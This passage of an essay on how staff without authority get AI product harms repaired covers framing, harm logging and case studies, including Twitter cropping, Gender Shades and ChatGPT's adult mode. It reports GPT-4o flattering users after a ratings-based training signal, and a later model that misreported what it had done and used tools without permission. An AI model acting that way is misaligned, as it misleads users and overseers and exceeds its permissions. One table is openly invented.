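The experiment controlled what people read, and its result conflicted with the surveys. Mayer suggested that participants may have answered according to how they thought managers should decide, with profit in mind. They also had no real budget and no company values to uphold. According to the paper's abstract, the surveys and the experiment together support the case for moral language, but that is hard to reconcile with the university's account of the experiment. The surveys are closer to an advocate's situation, but the conflicting results are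 a good reason to keep the business case.

Mayer also warned that moral language not explicitly linked to the organisation's values might backfire by showing how far the issue is from the company's main concerns. When moral language with that link worked, Mayer and colleagues attributed its effect to managers expecting to feel guilty, not to a stronger wish to help others. Tone therefore matters. In the interviews by Duran and colleagues, the executive who took an advocate's presentation as an accusation of racism rejected the premise instead of feeling obliged to act.

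The audience may matter as well. *Does the Moral Case Work at Work?* (Mayer, 2016) presents preliminary results from three studies of how a company's reasons for valuing diversity affected managers' hiring decisions. The business case worked better with white men, and the moral case with women and members of racial minorities. An advocate addressing a mixed team might therefore need both.

Moral and economic arguments aren't always separate. *How moral arguments influence economic decisions and organizational legitimacy* (Schröder, 2013) examined five disputes about moving production to low-cost countries. In these disputes, appeals to values could change what managers regarded as economically rational. Managers could also lose legitimacy inside their own company when a decision was called immoral, which put economic pressure on them.

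The link to the company's mission is the most useful finding for advocates, because an argument based on it doesn't depend on how many people are affected. If the company that runs the five-language assistant promises on its website to serve every customer equally well, the advocate can say, "We promise equal service, and we fail people who write in language E almost six times as often as people who write in language A." The same argument would work for the language with 4,000 requests a week, whose business case takes three years to pay off. It would work much less well at a company that has made no such promise, or when the harm comes from how the company makes money.

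### Raising a problem with a solution attached

Bringing a solution should help an advocate get attention for a problem. Dutton and Ashford predicted that an issue would get more attention if top managers thought they could resolve it, and an intervention specification shows a product team that it can fix the problem. But an advocate who raises only problems with a ready solution will leave out those that nobody yet knows how to fix, which may be the most serious.

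The advocate's choice of solution can also hide the cause of a harm. Late mitigations make sense for each individual launch, and one participant in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues favoured them over collecting new data. But if missing data caused the harm, every later product trained on the same data could have the same problem and need another late mitigation.

A ready-made solution may provoke resistance too. Some product teams resented ethics staff for telling them "what's right on our platform" and believed they knew their systems best. A team that objects to the proposed fix may argue about it and never discuss the harm. An advocate can avoid this by getting the team to agree on the failure rate first, then presenting the fix as one option.

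None of the interview studies of AI advocates compared concerns raised with and without a solution, so the balance of these effects is unknown. An advocate could keep one list of harms with a specification ready and another of harms that still need research, and show the team both. For a harm on the second list, the advocate might ask for two weeks of an engineer's time to find the cause. A product manager can schedule that work, and it keeps the harm in view.

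### The records that would settle it

To find out whether its advocates' methods narrow what gets repaired, a company could log every harm the advocates find, including those they decide not to raise. For each harm, the log would record how many people it affects, what kind of argument the advocate made, what the advocate asked for and what the team shipped. After a year, someone outside the team would check whether the fix still worked and whether it had removed the cause or only the symptom.

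The invented figures below show why all of this matters. They cover 240 harms that one company's advocates found in a year.

| How advocates raised the harm | Harms found | Team shipped a mitigation | Mitigation removed the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a legal risk | 60 | 42 (70%) | 12 (20%) |
| As a quality defect | 80 | 40 (50%) | 24 (30%) |
| As a breach of the company's values | 20 | 6 (30%) | 5 (25%) |
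| They did not raise it | 80 | 4 (5%) | 4 (5%) |
| Total | 240 | 92 (38%) | 45 (19%) |

Teams shipped a mitigation for 55 per cent of the harms that advocates raised (88 of 160) and removed the cause of 19 per cent of all the harms found. The legal frame led to the most mitigations, but the quality frame was better at getting teams to remove causes. If the 80 harms that nobody raised mostly affected small groups or would have been expensive to repair, the log would support the argument about minimum viable ethics. If they were mostly trivial, it would suggest that the advocates had chosen their priorities well.

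The company couldn't tell from the log alone whether a frame caused a repair, because advocates naturally use the legal frame for harms that carry legal risk. When two frames are both accurate, the company could randomly choose which one the advocate leads with and compare the results. It could also test whether proposing a solution affects repairs by randomly sending some reports with a specification and others with only the evidence of harm, provided that every team got the specification within a few weeks.

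A company's lawyers may object to the log because a list of known, unrepaired harms could be damaging evidence in a lawsuit. That would be a serious obstacle and may help explain why such records are hard to find. Several companies could reduce the risk by giving outside researchers only the counts, without describing the harms or naming the products.

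## Can people without authority change a product? Three cases

Few companies would publish every harm their advocates found, but public records of some product decisions show who objected, what the decision-makers knew and what they did. OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT in April 2025 because it flattered users. Twitter stopped automatically cropping standard photographs in its phone apps in 2021, after users accused the software of racial bias. Three companies improved their face-analysis software after an outside audit in 2018. A further case, from 2026, concerns a ChatGPT feature that OpenAI announced and then shelved.

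### OpenAI's flattering update

OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its answers were geared to pleasing people even when this was bad for them. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week later, explains how the update came to be released.

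The concern raised before launch came from expert testers, experienced designers of model behaviour who spend time with each new version and judge whether its answers seem helpful and respectful. OpenAI informally calls their work "vibe checks". Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried more about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although staff had discussed that risk for a while.

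The rest of the evidence favoured a launch. Offline evaluations, which are prepared tests run before users see a model, generally looked good, including those on behaviour. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy. The company's researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on ChatGPT, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

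OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of what it called the testers' "subjective flags". It launched the update, and later said this was the wrong call. Willison (2025), a developer outside the company, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers.

The A/B test was also badly suited to finding this fault. During training, a model receives reward signals, which are scores that make highly rated answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, as saying that the company "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used the feedback. OpenAI's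 A/B tests also rely partly on these ratings, so a model that has learned to win users' approval will probably do well in those tests.

For two days after the launch, OpenAI watched users' feedback and its own internal signals. By Sunday 27 April, these clearly showed that the model was not behaving as intended. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

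The testers' warning would have been harder to set aside if it had come with a count and examples. Suppose a tester had written 100 messages in which a user describes a reckless plan, then sent them to both versions. If the old version had praised 10 of the plans and the new one 40, the decision-makers would have had a number to weigh against the A/B test, and 40 answers to read. But the testers would first have had to work out what felt wrong, which may have been the hardest part.

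Before this episode, the evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user. OpenAI also measured deception and hallucination, in which a model states false things as fact, but mainly to track overall progress. On 2 May 2025 it committed to blocking launches over problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality, even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' judgement and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and, for some releases, an early trial with volunteers. These commitments gave testers' opinions more weight, but OpenAI did not give testers the power to stop a launch.

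In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns during internal testing, according to Zeff's Wall Street Journal report, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The company had been aiming for an October launch. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to press on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. OpenAI said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

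Deception was on the list OpenAI drew up in 2025, so the company seems to have kept that part of its promise. Unlike the GPT-4o testers, the researchers also had test results showing that the new model was worse than the old one. But OpenAI had other reasons for caution. Zeff describes a summer of reports about AI systems going rogue across the industry. Waiting may also have been easier than usual, because the company had released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model up to then, on 3 September, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records. It is unclear whether the researchers could have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra if the company's leaders had wanted to ship it. OpenAI announced its formal review stages only in November.

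### Twitter's image cropping

In January 2018 Twitter began using a machine-learning model to crop photographs for users' timelines. The model, trained on records of people's eye movements, gave every part of a picture a saliency score, which estimates how likely someone is to look there first. The software centred the crop on the single highest-scoring point, so a tiny difference in score between two people could put one of them in the crop every time and leave the other out.

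Twitter had tested the model for bias before using it. According to Twitter's *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020), staff put two faces from different groups in one picture, recorded which face the model selected, and repeated this 200 times for each pair of groups. They found no racial or gender bias. But 200 trials leave a margin of error of about 7 percentage points either way, so a model that selected white faces 54 per cent of the time could easily have passed.

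On 18 September 2020 Colin Madland, a white PhD student, tweeted that the software favoured his face over that of a Black colleague. Other users tweeted tests with their own pictures over the weekend, and the most popular drew hundreds of thousands of likes and retweets. According to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021), Kyra Yee, an engineer on Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, opened her laptop on Monday to find a flood of messages from colleagues.

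The tweets were vivid, but they couldn't show how the software treated people in general. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) mentions a user who pointed this out at the time. Another user ran 92 trials with faces on a plain white background and found that the software favoured Black faces.

Twitter committed to relying less on automatic cropping before it had measurements that justified the change. In its statement on 1 October, 13 days after Madland's tweet, it said its analyses had shown no racial or gender bias but accepted that automatic cropping could cause harm.

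The ethics team and a colleague from another research group then investigated for four months. They placed photographs of two celebrities side by side and recorded which one the model chose, 10,000 times for each pair of groups, which reduced the margin of error to about 1 point. An unbiased model would choose each group half the time. The figures in Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) work out as follows:

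| Comparison | Group the model preferred | How often it chose that group |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | Women | 58% |
| White and Black people | White people | 54% |
| White and Black women | White women | 57% |
| White and Black men | White men | 52% |

A reluctant team could have disputed these numbers. The model chose Black people 46 per cent of the time and white people 54 per cent, a ratio of about 85 per cent, which would pass the four-fifths rule, although the ratio of about 75 per cent for Black and white women would fail it. The racial results also depended on the method. When Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately before comparing the scores, the model favoured Black men over white men, and its preference for white women shrank. They suspected that contrast was partly responsible for the racial disparity, because lighter skin stood out against the dark backgrounds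 in most of the celebrity photographs.

Users had also complained that the software cropped pictures to women's bodies. The researchers found that about three in every 100 crops missed the head, for men and women alike, usually because the model had picked out something like the number on a sports shirt. This didn't show a systematic bias. But someone who sees a picture cropped to a woman's chest doesn't know that a shirt number caused the crop, and may find it just as demeaning.

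For this reason, Yee and colleagues did not recommend adjusting the model to make the percentages equal. They argued that a fairness metric couldn't capture what a crop means to the people who see it, and that even an unbiased crop takes a decision away from the person who posted the picture. They compared the existing method with five alternatives. Twitter could pick a high-scoring point at random, average the high-scoring points, offer users a few points to pick from, or let users choose any point. The fifth option, showing the whole photograph, was easy to build and needed no model, but very long or wide pictures would appear tiny or leave blank space.

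Twitter chose to show the whole photograph when it had standard proportions. It began testing this in March 2021 and extended it to everyone using its phone apps in May, along with a preview of how each picture would look. That September, a spokesperson told Tech Brew that decommissioning the cropping model was still "a work in progress" and that uncropped photographs had yet to reach the website.

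Executives' support was also important to the ethics team's next project, a contest in the summer of 2021 that offered outsiders prizes of $500 to $3,500 for finding more biases in the cropping model. Rumman Chowdhury, the team's director, got approval from the chief technology officer, Parag Agrawal. Jutta Williams, who led the team's product work, then had to deal with the legal, security, marketing and budget staff, and found that reminding them of Agrawal's support helped the project go ahead. The winner showed that the model favoured young, slim and light-skinned faces. Sasha Costanza-Chock of the Algorithmic Justice League, an advocacy group, praised much of the scoring but objected that entries earned extra points for biases affecting more people. This discouraged work on biases against small groups such as trans people, much as a business case does.

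Twitter dismissed the whole team during mass layoffs in November 2022, VentureBeat reported. Chowdhury had hoped to turn the prize competition into a permanent programme, which would have needed staff and money. Showing whole photographs needed neither once the engineers had built it, so that change had a better chance of lasting after the people who argued for it had left.

### Gender Shades and the re-audit

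In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of software that guesses whether a face belongs to a man or a woman. They tested products from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the Chinese company that makes Face++. Most test photo collections contained few women or people with dark skin, so Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced one from pictures of members of parliament. They measured errors separately for darker-skinned women, darker-skinned men, lighter-skinned women and lighter-skinned men.

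On 19 December 2017 the researchers sent the companies the paper with the company names removed. The New York Times reported the findings, with names, on 9 February 2018. Security researchers handle software flaws in a similar way, giving the maker time to prepare a fix but setting a date after which the flaw becomes public. IBM released a new version 66 days after the paper was sent, Microsoft after 189 days and Megvii after 190.

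*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the products again on 21 August 2018. It added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and the small face-recognition firm Kairos. In the table, the gap is the difference in error rate between the groups each product served worst and best.

| Company | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
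|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii (Face++) | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

Error rates at the three audited companies fell most for darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. In August 2018 Amazon's product still misclassified 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5 per cent, while both made no errors on lighter-skinned men. The audited products also became more accurate overall, so the companies did not have to give up accuracy to make them fairer.

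The comparison suggests that being named in the audit made a difference, but doesn't prove it. Nobody had tested Amazon's and Kairos's products in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse start. Microsoft and IBM both mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions, which is better evidence that it influenced them. Naming several competitors at once probably also helped, because none of them would want to be the last with a bad score.

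Companies also dispute numbers. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46 per cent for darker-skinned women, compared with 16.97 per cent in the re-audit. IBM had counted only the answers to which its software gave a confidence score of at least 99 per cent. When an advocate and a team agree on a metric, they should therefore also agree on which results count.

Because the auditors worked outside the companies, they could publish without a manager's permission and didn't have to persuade an engineer to make time. The companies couldn't reorganise their team or give it other work. The auditors tested the products as a paying developer would, so they needed no internal access. But such testing can breach a product's terms of use or even US computer-crime law, and outsiders can't see why a product fails. Buolamwini and Gebru measured the failures and left the companies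 to work out how to fix them.

The companies fixed the errors the audit had measured. Their statements suggest that they relied largely on more varied training data, and IBM built one collection from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them. Guessing gender is only one use of face analysis. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested how well 189 face-recognition algorithms could tell whether two pictures show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

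A lower error rate left open whether the police should use face recognition at all. In June 2020, during widespread protests over racial injustice in the United States, IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until there was a federal law. By then civil rights groups, shareholders and members of Congress had cited the audit in their own campaigns, but the companies gave up customers only under far more pressure than the audit alone had created.

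### ChatGPT's adult mode

In October 2025 OpenAI's Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow adults to have sexually explicit conversations. OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in December, then postponed it to early 2026. In March 2026 it shelved the feature indefinitely, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which drew on reporting by the Financial Times.

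One set of objections came from OpenAI's council on well-being and AI. OpenAI lists psychologists and a former paediatrician among its members. The council unanimously opposed the plan when the company briefed it in January. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that members expected some users to become emotionally dependent and minors to get round the age check. One warned that OpenAI might create a "sexy suicide coach". The phrase was short and shocking, and it referred to a danger the company already recognised. OpenAI was facing at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

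The decision-makers also knew that OpenAI's planned age check, which estimated users' ages instead of checking their documents, had been wrong about 10 per cent of the time in internal tests. Some of those errors would have kept adults out, and others would have let minors in. Engineers had trouble making the models produce legal sexual content without producing illegal scenarios. Some employees doubted that the feature suited the company's mission.

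Investors may have had the most influence. Some asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a product with a "relatively small upside". The company did not drop the feature immediately after the council's January vote, which suggests the advisers' warning was not enough by itself. The Next Web also reports that OpenAI shut down Sora, its video generator, in the same week and was refocusing on its main business, so it might have postponed adult mode anyway. In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

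### Comparing the cases

The table separates the GPT-4o update before and after its launch, because the same company made opposite decisions about the same model within days.

| Decision | Concrete example | Number the team accepted | Ready fix | Authority or outside pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before launch | None reported | Yes, but it favoured launching | Keep the old version | Testers could only advise | Launched |
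| GPT-4o after launch | Users' own conversations | None reported | Restore the old version | Users' feedback | Withdrawn |
| Twitter cropping | Photographs posted by users | Yes, after Twitter had promised to change | Show the whole photograph | Public criticism, then executives' support | Cropping reduced |
| Gender Shades | Faces the software got wrong | Error rates for each group | None supplied | Press coverage and named competitors | Errors reduced |
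| Adult mode | A phrase that echoed existing lawsuits | Age estimate wrong 10% of the time | Don't launch | Investors, lawsuits and advisers | Shelved |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | None reported | Worse results than its predecessor | Don't launch | Concern about recent AI incidents | Not released |

The two GPT-4o decisions come closest to a fair comparison. A fix was available both times, and it would have been even easier before launch, when OpenAI only had to hold back the update. Having a fix available was therefore not enough to make the company act. By 27 April it had seen how the update behaved with ordinary users, who were also complaining about it. The concrete examples and outside pressure arrived together, so it is impossible to tell which changed the decision.

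Numbers did not always help advocates. Twitter promised to change in response to public examples, while its own figures still showed no bias. The complaint in the Gender Shades audit was entirely about error rates, and the companies began working to lower them. At OpenAI, decision-makers trusted an A/B test result that did not measure the harm. A metric that a team accepts helps an advocate only if it would get worse when the harm does.

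None of the changes required a company to give up its main business. OpenAI went back to a model it had already built, Twitter removed a convenience, and the face-analysis companies ended up with more accurate products. Adult mode had not yet earned anything. We can learn little from these cases about harms that companies profit from. The closest example is the sale of face recognition to the police, which continued for more than two years after the audit.

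In every case where the product changed, people with decision rights made the change, usually under pressure from outside. This pattern fits the view that persuasion cannot replace authority, but it could also arise because reporters and users rarely hear about a product until there is a public dispute. The table therefore can't show whether outside pressure is necessary for a product to change or only for the public to find out about the change.

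Three selected cases, even with two more from 2026, cannot show what caused a company to act. Each company faced several kinds of pressure at once, and there is no similar company that faced all but one of them for comparison. OpenAI and Twitter also wrote much of the record themselves afterward, when they had reason to show that they had learned from what happened.

Companies seldom publicise cases in which staff without authority persuaded a product team to act, or failed to. If a product manager delays a model for a week because a tester says it feels wrong, the company doesn't announce it. Refusals are just as hard to see. In June 2025 OpenAI employees reviewed the account of a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence. About a dozen discussed it, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder. OpenAI closed the account but did not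 alert the police, because it judged that the activity did not meet its criteria for an imminent threat. The discussion became public only months later, after the user became the suspect in a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Altman had apologised to the town. OpenAI had also written to a Canadian minister about immediate steps it was taking in response.
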